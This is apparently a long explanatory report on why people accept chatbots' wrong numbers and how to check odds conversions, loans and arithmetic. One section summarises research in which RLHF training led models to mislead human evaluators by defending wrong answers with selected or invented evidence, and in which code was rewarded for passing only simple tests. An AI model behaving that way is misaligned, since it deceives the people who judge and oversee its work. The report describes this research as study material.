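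A run of correct answers can also make people less wary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

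Better chatbots could make people less watchful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets 30% of its answers wrong and users catch half of those errors, so 15% of its answers mislead them. If a better chatbot gets 10% wrong but users catch only one error in ten, 9% of its answers mislead them. The better chatbot still misleads users less often, but the improvement is smaller than the drop in its error rate.

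People may accept wrong numbers partly because they defer to advice whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The label made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

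Training may also make a chatbot's advice more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't spot an error, they may rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to mislead. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied carrying.) They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They then gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

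The researchers tried two sources of reward. One predicted how people would judge arguments in this task, and the other predicted general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Evaluators' mistakes | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong judgements, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| All wrong judgements, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
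| Wrong answers accepted, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |

After the task-specific training, evaluators who read the model's arguments were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random between the two answers. They approved the model's answers more often than before, although the answers were barely more accurate. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, partly by selecting favourable evidence or inventing it.

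Something similar happened with computer programs. The researchers rewarded another small model, DeepSeek Coder 7B, for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to rely on simple tests. Ten students judged the model's programs, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

These models are far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had limited time, so the percentages do not describe today's chatbots. The incentive to be persuasive also depends on how a model is rewarded. If training compares the final figure with a known right answer, a persuasive wrong figure gets no reward. But questions about money often have no known right answer, especially when they depend on which rule applies or which warning to include, so human approval may still shape the reply.

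Later work suggests that parts of the problem remain. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems often produce answers that fit a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. The physicians who gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one were responding to the same kind of cue as the evaluators. Neither finding shows that RLHF was the cause.

### Turning away from a tool after an error

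People can also trust automated systems too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor error, and to judge it more harshly than a human adviser who makes the same mistake. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how people respond to such errors from a generative AI tool.

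In one study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written instruction. The attempts included one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

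If participants expected the tool to keep succeeding 90% of the time, a try was worth 45 cents on average (0.9 × 50). At a success rate of 50%, it was worth 25 cents. The bids therefore started far too low and fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. But it suggests that people can undervalue a good tool and still respond too weakly to evidence that a tool is bad.

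Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, since a tool that fails at something simple seems harder to predict. Participants who saw easy-task errors did bid slightly less on average, 23 cents against 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, and that someone who can see that a tool fails on simple diagrams knows when to avoid it, however odd the pattern. They point out that calculators are also very unlike people, yet users rely on them without hesitation because their strengths are predictable.

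A null result of this size doesn't rule out a modest effect. Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' stated expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard tasks did, and earlier studies found that people rate a system as less accurate after it fails at something easy. Chatbots' mistakes with numbers also lack the clear pattern that these participants saw. A user can't easily tell which sums have awkward carries, or which tax questions depend on a rule that the model gets wrong.

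Professionals reject good advice as well, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues, where physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the system's right answer only 64.3% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomized trials in which physicians working with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias may coexist because aversion depends on seeing the error. Anthis and colleagues showed people every failure and then a summary of the results. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension usually gets no such feedback. Participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues got none either, and an always-wrong assistant often persuaded them. Even seeing an error may not stop people from relying on a tool. LaCour and colleagues found that students who had become suspicious of the calculator went on using it as often as the others.

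### From calculators to chatbots

The calculator studies show how little people check when a tool gives them a number, but the students had good reason to trust a calculator. Real calculators almost never get a sum wrong, and a strange result usually means a typing mistake. Many people know that chatbots make errors, so they may read a chatbot's figure more sceptically. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can also show worked steps.

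Other differences, however, could make chatbot users more likely than the students to accept a wrong number. The students chose each operation themselves, so they had at least thought about what the sum meant. A chatbot user can hand over the whole problem, including the choice of formula, and so has less to compare the answer with. The studies by Lyell and colleagues and the research on the Pakistani physicians are closer to this situation because participants had to judge advice as well as arithmetic, but those participants had professional training that a non-expert user lacks.

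Chatbots also give explanations with their numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make the output seem more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed did not directly test whether fluent language increases automation bias.

People may accept a wrong number partly because it looks precise. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues that a score such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and authoritative even to teachers who know that the detection tool makes mistakes, and that it can settle their judgement before they have read the essay closely. A figure like 55.8% could have the same effect, since the decimal place suggests a careful calculation.

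Concrete wording, which helped the students most, is also likely to help less here. It worked because everyone knows roughly how old a grandmother can be. A football match is just as concrete, but most readers have no similar sense of its odds.

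## Testing converted betting odds against what must be true

A user who asks a chatbot what probabilities are implied by odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00 can test the reply without knowing how the model got it. Every right answer meets certain conditions, called necessary properties, so a reply that breaks one must be wrong. Meeting a condition doesn't prove a reply right, because many wrong answers meet it too. Working out the right answer shows which conditions to look for.

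### From odds to probabilities

If a bookmaker took no profit, decimal odds would equal 1 divided by the probability. An outcome with a 50% chance would have odds of 2.00, and a £1 bet on it would return £1 on average. Real odds are a little lower. The Dublin economist Karl Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin*, writes them as:

odds = (1 − m) / p

In this formula, p is the probability the bookmaker has in mind and m is the margin. Nobody can recover both from a single price. But with the odds for every outcome, and the assumption that m is the same for all of them, the calculation takes three steps:

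1. Divide 1 by each of the odds. This gives 1/1.50 = 0.667, 1/4.20 = 0.238 and 1/7.00 = 0.143.
2. Add these inverse odds to get the booksum, also known as the overround. The exact total is 22/21, or about 1.048.
3. Divide each of the inverse odds by the booksum. This gives 0.636, 0.227 and 0.136.

The last step, normalization, scales the inverse odds so that they add up to 1. This follows from Whelan's formula, in which each probability equals (1 − m) divided by the odds. Because the probabilities have to total 1, (1 − m) times the booksum must be 1. The margin, m, is therefore 1 − 1/booksum. For this match it is 1 − 21/22, or 4.5%.

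A common shortcut subtracts 1 from the booksum, which gives 4.8%. Whelan finds this error in many online calculators. The error is small for a football match, but at a booksum of 1.5 the shortcut gives a margin of 50% when the true figure is 33%. Whelan's companion page, *Calculating the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin*, has two free spreadsheets that use the right formula.

Sometimes two figures disagree only because "margin" has more than one meaning. In a guide to an odds-conversion package for the statistical software R, hosted by the R Project, "margin" means the booksum minus 1. By that definition, the bookmaker in the example has a margin of 4.8%. It keeps 4.8p for every £1 it pays out, or 4.5p of every £1 that customers stake. A chatbot that reports 4.8% is wrong only if it describes the figure as a share of stakes.

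A booksum of 1.048 is normal for football. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports an average of 1.05 across all 104 matches of the tournament. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 1.02 to 1.07 for the English Premier League.

### Why there is more than one defensible answer

Simple division is exactly right only if the bookmaker takes the same margin on every outcome, and bookmakers usually don't. Bettors lose more on average backing outsiders than backing favourites, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias.

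Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, found the bias in 84,230 football matches and 55,988 tennis matches. They sorted the bets into ten groups by their odds, and the average payout per £1 bet fell as the odds rose, most sharply for the longest odds. Bets on favourites still lost money on average, and even the 1% of football bets with the shortest odds paid back an average of 99.7p per £1.

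Hegarty and Whelan also fitted a straight line to the difference between how often an outcome happened and its normalized probability. For football, the fitted difference was −0.025 + 0.075 × the normalized probability. On the odds in the example, this would raise the home win from 63.6% to about 65.9% and lower the away win from 13.6% to about 12.2%. A £1 bet would then lose about 1p on average on the home win and about 15p on the away win. The line averages over 22 European leagues, so it is more reliable for the direction of the correction than for its size in any one match.

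Several other methods try to allow for the bias using nothing but the odds. Each makes a different assumption about how the bookmaker adds the margin:

- **Additive:** the bookmaker adds the same amount to every probability. With three outcomes and an excess of 0.048, that is about 1.6 percentage points each.
- **Power:** the inverse odds are the true probabilities raised to a fixed power. To reverse this, the user raises each of the inverse odds to a power k that makes the total 1. For this match k is about 1.055, which shrinks small numbers proportionally more than large ones.
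- **Shin:** a small share of bettors, z, already know the result, and the bookmaker sets the odds to protect itself from them. The economist Hyun Song Shin developed this model in the early 1990s. For this match z comes out at about 2.4%.

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) add their own method in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*. They assume that the bookmaker wants to be equally confident of a profit on every outcome, so they reduce each of the inverse odds by the same number of standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty.

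In the table, r is the inverse odds for an outcome, B is the booksum and n is the number of outcomes. In the last row, c is whatever number makes the total 1.

| Method | Formula | Home | Draw | Away | Average return on £1 (home, draw, away) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple division | r / B | 0.636 | 0.227 | 0.136 | 95p, 95p, 95p |
| Additive | r − (B − 1)/n | 0.651 | 0.222 | 0.127 | 98p, 93p, 89p |
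| Power | r^k | 0.652 | 0.220 | 0.128 | 98p, 92p, 90p |
| Shin | [√(z² + 4(1 − z)r²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)] | 0.647 | 0.223 | 0.129 | 97p, 94p, 91p |
| Goto and colleagues | r − c√(1 − r) | 0.655 | 0.221 | 0.124 | 98p, 93p, 87p |

Goto and colleagues compared all of these methods except the additive one on 90,014 football matches, using odds from five bookmakers. They scored each method by log loss, which penalizes a forecast for giving a low probability to the actual result. Simple division scored worst for all five bookmakers. Goto and colleagues' own method scored best for three, and the power method scored best for the other two.

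The differences were tiny. At Interwetten, the bookmaker with the widest gap between methods, simple division gave the actual result a typical probability of 36.58%, and the best method gave it 36.62%. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published scores.) Goto and colleagues invented one of the methods they tested, so its narrow wins should be treated with some caution, but this doesn't cast doubt on the poor results for simple division.

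Simple division's one advantage was that it alone predicted a number of draws that did not differ significantly from the real number at any of the five bookmakers. The other methods tended to predict too few. Goto and colleagues suspect that the favourite-longshot bias is weaker for draws, so a correction that treats a draw like any other outsider lowers its probability too much.

The choice of method also affects matches with only two possible results. Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities*, collected seven published methods for converting American odds and showed that they give only three different answers. For one example pair of odds, the favourite's chance is 60.1% under one answer and 60.4% under the other two, which differ only in the second decimal place.

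A user who asks two chatbots about the football match might therefore get 63.6% from one and 65.2% from the other without either having made a mistake. Simple division is the usual method and the easiest to check, but it probably understates a strong favourite's chances. When the answers differ by this much, it makes sense to ask each chatbot which method it used. No method in the table gives a figure close to 55.8%.

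### Conditions that every right answer meets

Each probability must lie between 0 and 1, but even an established conversion method can break this rule. The R Project's guide gives an example of the additive method for a race with six runners whose inverse odds are 0.87, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The method subtracts about 0.042 from each, which leaves the last two runners with probabilities of −2.2% and −3.2%. A model could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still return an impossible answer.

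The probabilities must also add up to 1, apart from rounding, if exactly one of the outcomes can happen. (The same limit applies to a model's confidence in several competing answers.)

The probabilities should add up to the number of outcomes that win, which is 2 for reaching a final and 3 for finishing in the top three. The R Project's guide gives a set of odds for reaching a final, with the favourite at 1.60. Scaling the probabilities to a total of 2 by simple division gives that team a 60% chance. A model that scaled them to 1 by default would give it 30%, and a user who checked only for a total of 100% would miss the error.

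Shorter odds must convert to higher probabilities. If the home win has the lowest odds, it must have the highest probability, and two outcomes with the same odds must have the same probability. All the methods in the table preserve this order.

The most useful property of simple division is that multiplying each probability by its odds gives the same number for every outcome. That number is 1 − m, because each probability equals (1 − m) divided by the odds. For the right answer, 0.636 × 1.50, 0.227 × 4.20 and 0.136 × 7.00 all come to about 0.95. A non-expert can do these three multiplications in under a minute, without knowing why the check works.

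Rounding makes the products differ slightly, and long odds magnify the differences. A percentage rounded to one decimal place can be off by up to 0.05 of a point. At odds of 7.00 that changes the product by at most 0.0035, but at odds of 100 it changes it by up to 0.05, enough to hide a real error or suggest one that isn't there. For outsiders in a big horse race, the user should ask for more decimal places.

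Unequal products don't prove an error if the model used another method. But the average returns in the table above are the same products in pence, and they always fall from the favourite to the outsider because correcting for the favourite-longshot bias has that effect. Products that rise with the odds, or jump up in the middle, need another explanation.

A product above 1 is also suspicious. It means that, on the chatbot's own figures, the bet makes money for the bookmaker's customers on average. This can happen because bookmakers sometimes misprice matches, but simple division can't produce it when the booksum is above 1. Hegarty and Whelan used their fitted line to look for bets with an expected profit and found only 343 among 252,690 football bets.

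### Wrong answers that pass and fail

The first wrong answer to test reports the inverse odds as probabilities. They add up to 1.048 instead of 1, so the sum check catches the error. The home win would be 66.7%, about three points higher than if each inverse were divided by their total, and a reader shown only that figure could not run the sum check.

In the next example, a model takes 1/4.20 to be 0.248 instead of 0.238 and does everything else correctly. The booksum becomes 1.058, which is still normal for football. After normalization the probabilities are 63.0%, 23.5% and 13.5%, which add up to 100.0% and are in the right order. But multiplying each probability by its odds gives 0.946, 0.985 and 0.946, and the middle product differs from the other two.

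Normalization hid the mistake because it makes any three positive numbers add up to 1. A correct total afterwards therefore doesn't show that those numbers were right. Normalization also made all three probabilities wrong, although the model made only one mistake. The sum check works best on the inverse odds, before the model normalizes them, so a user should ask to see those as well.

American odds allow a larger mistake. Berkowitz and colleagues explain that a minus sign usually marks the favourite, and the number after it is the stake needed to win $100. The number after a plus sign is the winnings on a $100 stake. Odds of −200 mean staking $200 to win $100, or 1.50 in decimal form, while odds of +200 mean staking $100 to win $200, or 3.00.

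In American form, the odds for the match are −200, +320 and +600. If a model drops the minus sign, the inverse odds become 0.333, 0.238 and 0.143, with a booksum of 0.714. A total that far below 1 is a clear warning, because anyone could guarantee a profit by betting on all three results. Normalization removes this warning by making the probabilities sum to 1, and the reply gives 46.7%, 33.3% and 20.0%.

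The product check catches this error only if the user multiplies by the odds on the betting slip, which gives 0.70, 1.40 and 1.40. With the model's misread odds of 3.00 for the home win, all three products are 1.40. They match each other, as simple division requires, so the only sign of the error is that every bet would supposedly make a 40% profit.

The wrong reply from the start, which gave the home win 55.8%, was produced in a similar way. It used 1/(1 + odds), the rule for odds that exclude the stake, which gives 0.400, 0.192 and 0.125. These total only 0.717, and normalization then turns them into 55.8%, 26.8% and 17.4%.

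| Answer | Home, draw, away | Sum | Probability × odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by simple division | 0.636, 0.227, 0.136 | 1 | 0.955, 0.955, 0.955 |
| Inverse odds, not normalized | 0.667, 0.238, 0.143 | 1.048 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1/4.20 taken as 0.248, then normalized | 0.630, 0.235, 0.135 | 1 | 0.946, 0.985, 0.946 |
| −200 read as +200, then normalized | 0.467, 0.333, 0.200 | 1 | 0.700, 1.400, 1.400 |
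| Rule for odds without the stake, then normalized | 0.558, 0.268, 0.174 | 1 | 0.836, 1.126, 1.220 |

In all four wrong answers, the probabilities are between 0 and 1 and in the right order. The order check is more useful when the sides are closely matched. In an example from Berkowitz and colleagues, the favourite is at −160 and the underdog at +145. Reading −160 as +160 lowers the favourite's chance from 60.1% to 48.5%, so the underdog appears more likely to win.

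Researchers use the same kind of test on their own data. Hegarty and Whelan dropped 16 matches because the booksum was below 1, which suggested that someone had recorded the odds wrongly. Ding and colleagues corrected one set of World Cup odds because the bookmaker's implied share was "economically impossible". In both cases, the researchers could see that the odds were wrong without knowing the right probabilities.

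These wrong answers are constructed examples. No published test appears to measure how often language models convert odds incorrectly. *KellyBench* comes closest, since its models had to bet through the 2023–24 Premier League season at real odds, but Grady and colleagues scored them on the money they made or lost. All five models in the main results lost money on average, but that is weak evidence about their conversions, because a model can convert odds perfectly and still be bad at predicting football. One of the models, Kimi K2.5, wrote a staking formula that correctly subtracted 1 from the decimal odds to leave out the stake, but never used the formula when placing its bets.

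### Betting against probabilities that don't add up

Someone who bets using probabilities with the wrong total can be made to lose money whatever the result. Suppose this person treats the inverse odds as true probabilities and will buy or sell tickets at those prices, each paying £1 if its result happens. A trader could sell this person all three tickets for about £1.05 and pay out exactly £1 after the match. If the prices totalled 71p, as they do after the misread minus sign, the trader would buy all three instead and make 29p. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

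Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of stated probabilities is consistent with some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a profit against it (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). The largest guaranteed profit can therefore serve as a score for inconsistency, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer or waiting for the event.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test of this kind from ten rules that link the probabilities of related events. The simplest rule is that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Another covers conditional events. If a team has a 60% chance of reaching a final and a 50% chance of winning it once there, its chance of winning the tournament must be 30%. The researchers asked the model each question separately,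 then checked whether its answers followed the rules.

Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and, in a separate conversation, gives its opposite 60%. The researchers imagine a trader who can move both prices and whose reward depends on the logarithm of the change. The trader does best by moving them to 44.9% and 55.1%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first price and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

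For an event with stated probability p and an opposite with stated probability q, the general formula is:

score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Some tolerance makes sense for forecasts, because a useful model may give 48% one day and 50% the next. That threshold is too loose for converted odds, which are calculated and need tolerance only for rounding. The unnormalized figures for the football match, 0.667 for a home win and 0.381 for anything else, score only 0.0025 and pass.

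The test found many inconsistencies in models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposites 58% of the time on questions from prediction markets and 52% of the time on questions based on news articles.

More consistent forecasting systems also tended to be more accurate, though not on every check. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Across the systems they tested, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on the prediction-market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations were highest for the rule about conditional events, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the check on opposites, which is the closest to adding up a set of percentages, the correlation was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions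 but −0.36 on the news questions, where systems that failed the check more badly tended to be slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts until they fitted a given rule. The forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Similarly, the wrong football reply gets a perfect score of zero because its probabilities, 55.8% for a home win and 44.2% for anything else, add up to 100%.

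Making forecasts more consistent by training for accuracy seems easier than the reverse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast better reduced its guaranteed-profit score on these checks by 15%, although the model got worse on the check for opposites.

Newer models remain inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chances that a share's next daily return would fall within various ranges. In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 to one range and 0.3833 to the range next to it, but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. Suppose the model's probabilities set the prices of tickets that pay £1 if the return falls within their range. A trader could buy a third of a ticket on each part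 for 26.1p in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.2p. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the trader keeps 1.1p.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, depending on the model. Accuracy varied far less, though more consistent models were usually more accurate. Irrelevant remarks also affected consistency. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, became less consistent when the researchers told it that their phone battery was at 70%.

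When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 related questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Someone who wants usable figures is therefore better off asking for every outcome in the same message. But a model that sees all the outcomes together can make the total correct, as normalization does, so checking the sum is less likely to reveal a mistake. Asking about each outcome in a separate conversation is a harder test.

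### Household budgets and loans

The properties differ by field, but finding them always means working out what any correct answer must satisfy, then looking for a condition that connects the result to the original figures.

A percentage breakdown is almost exactly like a set of odds. Suppose a household spends £2,400 a month: £960 on rent, £480 on food, £360 on leisure, £312 on transport and £288 on bills. The correct shares are 40%, 20%, 15%, 13% and 12%. If a model miscopies the food figure as £408, it will report 41.2%, 17.5%, 15.5%, 13.4% and 12.4%. These still add up to 100.0% and are in the right order.

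Dividing each amount by its percentage is equivalent to multiplying by the odds. The result should be the same every time: £24, which is 1% of the £2,400 total. With the model's figures, food gives about £27 and everything else gives about £23. The food figure doesn't match the others, and the others are also wrong because they should give £24.

Percentages don't always have to add up to 100%. If a survey lets people choose more than one answer, the percentages can correctly total 150%, and a model that scales them down to 100% introduces an error.

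In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models placed bets from a fixed budget of imaginary money, and in three runs the planned bets exceeded the budget by about 0.2%. An error that small would be hard to notice by eye, but adding up the bets and comparing the total with the budget reveals it.

Loans have more properties to test. Suppose someone borrows £6,000 at 1% a month and repays it in 24 equal instalments. The repayments must cover the £6,000 plus interest, so each must be more than £250. The interest is £60 in the first month and falls as the borrower repays the debt, so each instalment must be less than £310. The correct figure is £282.44.

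A model that charges interest on the full £6,000 for the whole two years gets £1,440 in interest and an instalment of exactly £310. The total looks consistent, since 24 × £310 is £7,440, which equals the loan plus the interest. But £310 exceeds the upper limit, and a month-by-month calculation shows why it is too high. Each month, interest adds 1% to the balance and the payment reduces it, and the balance must reach zero at the last instalment. With payments of £310 it reaches zero in the 22nd month, and after all 24 the borrower would have overpaid by about £743.

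A full repayment schedule can pass all these tests and still use the wrong rate. If the lender's 12% a year already includes the effect of compounding, the monthly rate is about 0.95%, not 1%, and the instalment is £280.73. Both schedules end at zero and show interest falling every month, so the only way to tell which is right is to check the loan agreement.

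## Redoing the arithmetic

Few calculations have a test as sharp as multiplying each probability by its odds. A user can nearly always work the sum out again, though, and that will expose almost any arithmetic error. The steps go in this order:

1. Ask the model to list the inputs, the formula and each operation on a separate line.
2. Compare every input with its source, such as the bill, the betting slip or the loan agreement.
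3. Estimate the size of the result.
4. Recompute the result with a calculator, a spreadsheet or a program.
5. Compare the recomputed figure and its unit with the figure in the model's closing sentence.

Checking the inputs comes early because a wrong input makes the later results wrong too. Suppose a firm orders 4,387 items at £26 each, which costs £114,062. If the model misreads the quantity as 4,378, it will get £113,828. A user who copies 4,378 from the model's list into a calculator will get the same wrong total, so it is safer to type in the figures from the order form.

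### What an estimate catches

To estimate 4,387 × 26, a user can round it to 4,400 × 25, which is 110,000. An answer of 11,406 or 1,140,620 is then obviously wrong. Estimating is a good way to catch misplaced decimal points, wrong units, and multiplying instead of dividing.

Estimates are a poor way to catch a single wrong digit. If the model writes 114,162 instead of 114,062, the answer is off by only 0.09%, while the estimate is off by 3.6%. An estimate would also fail to catch most of the near misses in multiplication that Bolton and colleagues found.

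Misaligned columns are much easier to catch this way. In 555,555 + 123,456, both numbers are below a million, so the total must be below two million. A user can therefore reject the misaligned answer 5,679,006 without working out the correct total, 679,011.

### Casting out nines and elevens

Casting out nines is an old pencil-and-paper check for whole-number arithmetic. The user adds up a number's digits and repeats this with the total until one digit is left, counting 9 as 0. That digit is the number's remainder on division by nine. If the answer is correct, doing the same addition or multiplication with the remainders, and reducing the result to one digit in the same way, gives the answer's remainder.

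The digits of 4,387 add up to 22, and 2 + 2 is 4. The digits of 26 add up to 8. Since 4 × 8 is 32, and 3 + 2 is 5, the right answer must also reduce to 5. The digits of 114,062 add up to 14, which reduces to 5. Those of 114,162 add up to 15, which reduces to 6, so that answer is wrong.

The check works because shifting a number by whole places never changes its remainder on division by nine:

- 10^k − 1 is a row of k nines, so it is a multiple of 9.
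- Shifting n by k places changes it by 10^k × n − n = (10^k − 1) × n, which is also a multiple of 9, so the remainder stays the same.

A digit therefore counts the same in any position, so adding up the digits gives the remainder. For the same reason, the check can't detect digits in the wrong order. If the model swaps the 0 and the 6 and writes 114,602, the digits still add up to 14.

Casting out elevens catches that swap. The user starts from the right and alternately adds and subtracts the digits, then adds or subtracts 11 until the result is between 0 and 10. For 4,387 this gives 7 − 8 + 3 − 4 = −2, which becomes 9. For 26 it gives 6 − 2 = 4. Since 9 × 4 is 36, which is 3 more than a multiple of 11, the right answer must give 3. The correct product, 114,062, gives −8, which becomes 3, but the swapped version, 114,602, gives 4.

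Ten is one less than eleven, so each one-place shift flips the sign of the remainder on division by 11. The test therefore catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits and most one-place misalignments. It misses the error in 5,679,006 because the model shifted 555,555, a multiple of 11, and flipping the sign of a zero remainder changes nothing. If the model had shifted 123,456 instead, the total would have been 1,790,115, which leaves a remainder of 8, while the right answer leaves 3. Neither test ever detects a shift of two places.

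| Wrong answer | Right answer | Estimate | Nines | Elevens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114,162 | 114,062 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| 114,602 | 114,062 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| 5,679,006 | 679,011 | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| 1,790,115 | 679,011 | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |

Estimation and casting out nines work well together for checking addition. The two most common errors that Bie and colleagues found were wrong carries and misalignments. Casting out nines always catches a single wrong carry, because the error changes the total by a power of ten, such as 1, 10 or 100, and every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by nine. An estimate catches most misalignments. A wrong answer with random digits would pass casting out nines about one time in 9, and both remainder tests about one time in 99.

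Neither remainder test works on rounded figures, so they can't be used for most divisions or for the percentages in the football example. The user can check a division by multiplying back. If £6,766 split 12 ways comes to £563.83, then 563.83 × 12 should be close to 6,766, and it is 6,765.96.

Anyone with a phone may as well use its calculator, which takes no longer than the remainder tests and catches every error they do. The tests are still useful for very long numbers. Excel, for example, keeps only 15 significant digits, so it can't confirm the last digits of a 20-digit total.

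### Using a calculator or spreadsheet

A calculator is enough for one or two operations. For longer calculations, a mistyped figure becomes likely, so a spreadsheet is better because every entry stays visible. For the football match, the user types the three odds into cells A1 to A3, enters =1/A1 in B1 and =B1/SUM(B$1:B$3) in C1, and copies both formulas down to row 3. Column C then shows 0.636, 0.227 and 0.136. The same sheet can convert the odds for any match with three outcomes.

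Spreadsheets also have built-in standard financial formulas. For the £6,000 loan at 1% a month over 24 months, =PMT(1%,24,-6000) returns £282.44, so the user doesn't have to copy a repayment formula from the model.

When the recomputed figure differs from the model's, the user should first check their own typing, then go down the model's list of operations to find the first line where the results differ. If every line agrees but the final sentence gives a different number, the model has made a report error.

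### Asking the model to run a program

Many chatbots can write and run short programs. A user might ask, "Write a Python program that converts these odds into probabilities, run it, and show me the code and its output." An explicit request is useful because, without one, models often make poor choices about when to use a tool for calculations.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models use a calculator when they need one. Each model first tried each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without help, and the researchers counted a problem as needing a calculator if the model got it wrong even once. They then offered the calculator. Llama 3.2 3B needed it for 2,085 problems and skipped it on 1,559 of them, or 75%. Qwen3-8B skipped it on only 24% of the problems where it needed the calculator,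 but also used it on 1,526 problems that it had got right all ten times.

Larger models also make poor choices about when to use a calculator. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models a calculator and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't use it on many word problems with large numbers where it would have helped. In a set of plain multiplications, Mistral Small 3.1 used the calculator 11% of the time and got 29% of the answers right, while Gemma 3 27B used it every time and got nearly all of them right.

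The wording of the instructions can affect whether a model uses a calculator. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a 2026 paper on training small models, describes an experiment in which a Gemma 3 model never used the calculator when instructed to do so only if direct calculation risked an error. After the researchers changed the wording, the same model used it 12.2% of the time before any training.

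Builders could make the model use a tool for everything, but that has drawbacks. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models made 0.93 tool calls on average even for simple questions, and that Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower with tools than without in one comparison. This is probably because the calls filled the model's working text with unnecessary material. The extra call is still usually worthwhile for someone who needs one exact figure. Telling the model to think for longer is a weaker remedy. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini and found that the highest thinking setting used 21.3 times as much text as the lowest but did worse on some tasks.

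A calculator helps only if the model can use the result. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for all 1,000 of the longest multiplications and still got every one wrong. On the word problems, having to use the calculator corrected 10 of its wrong answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong.

### Confirming that the program ran

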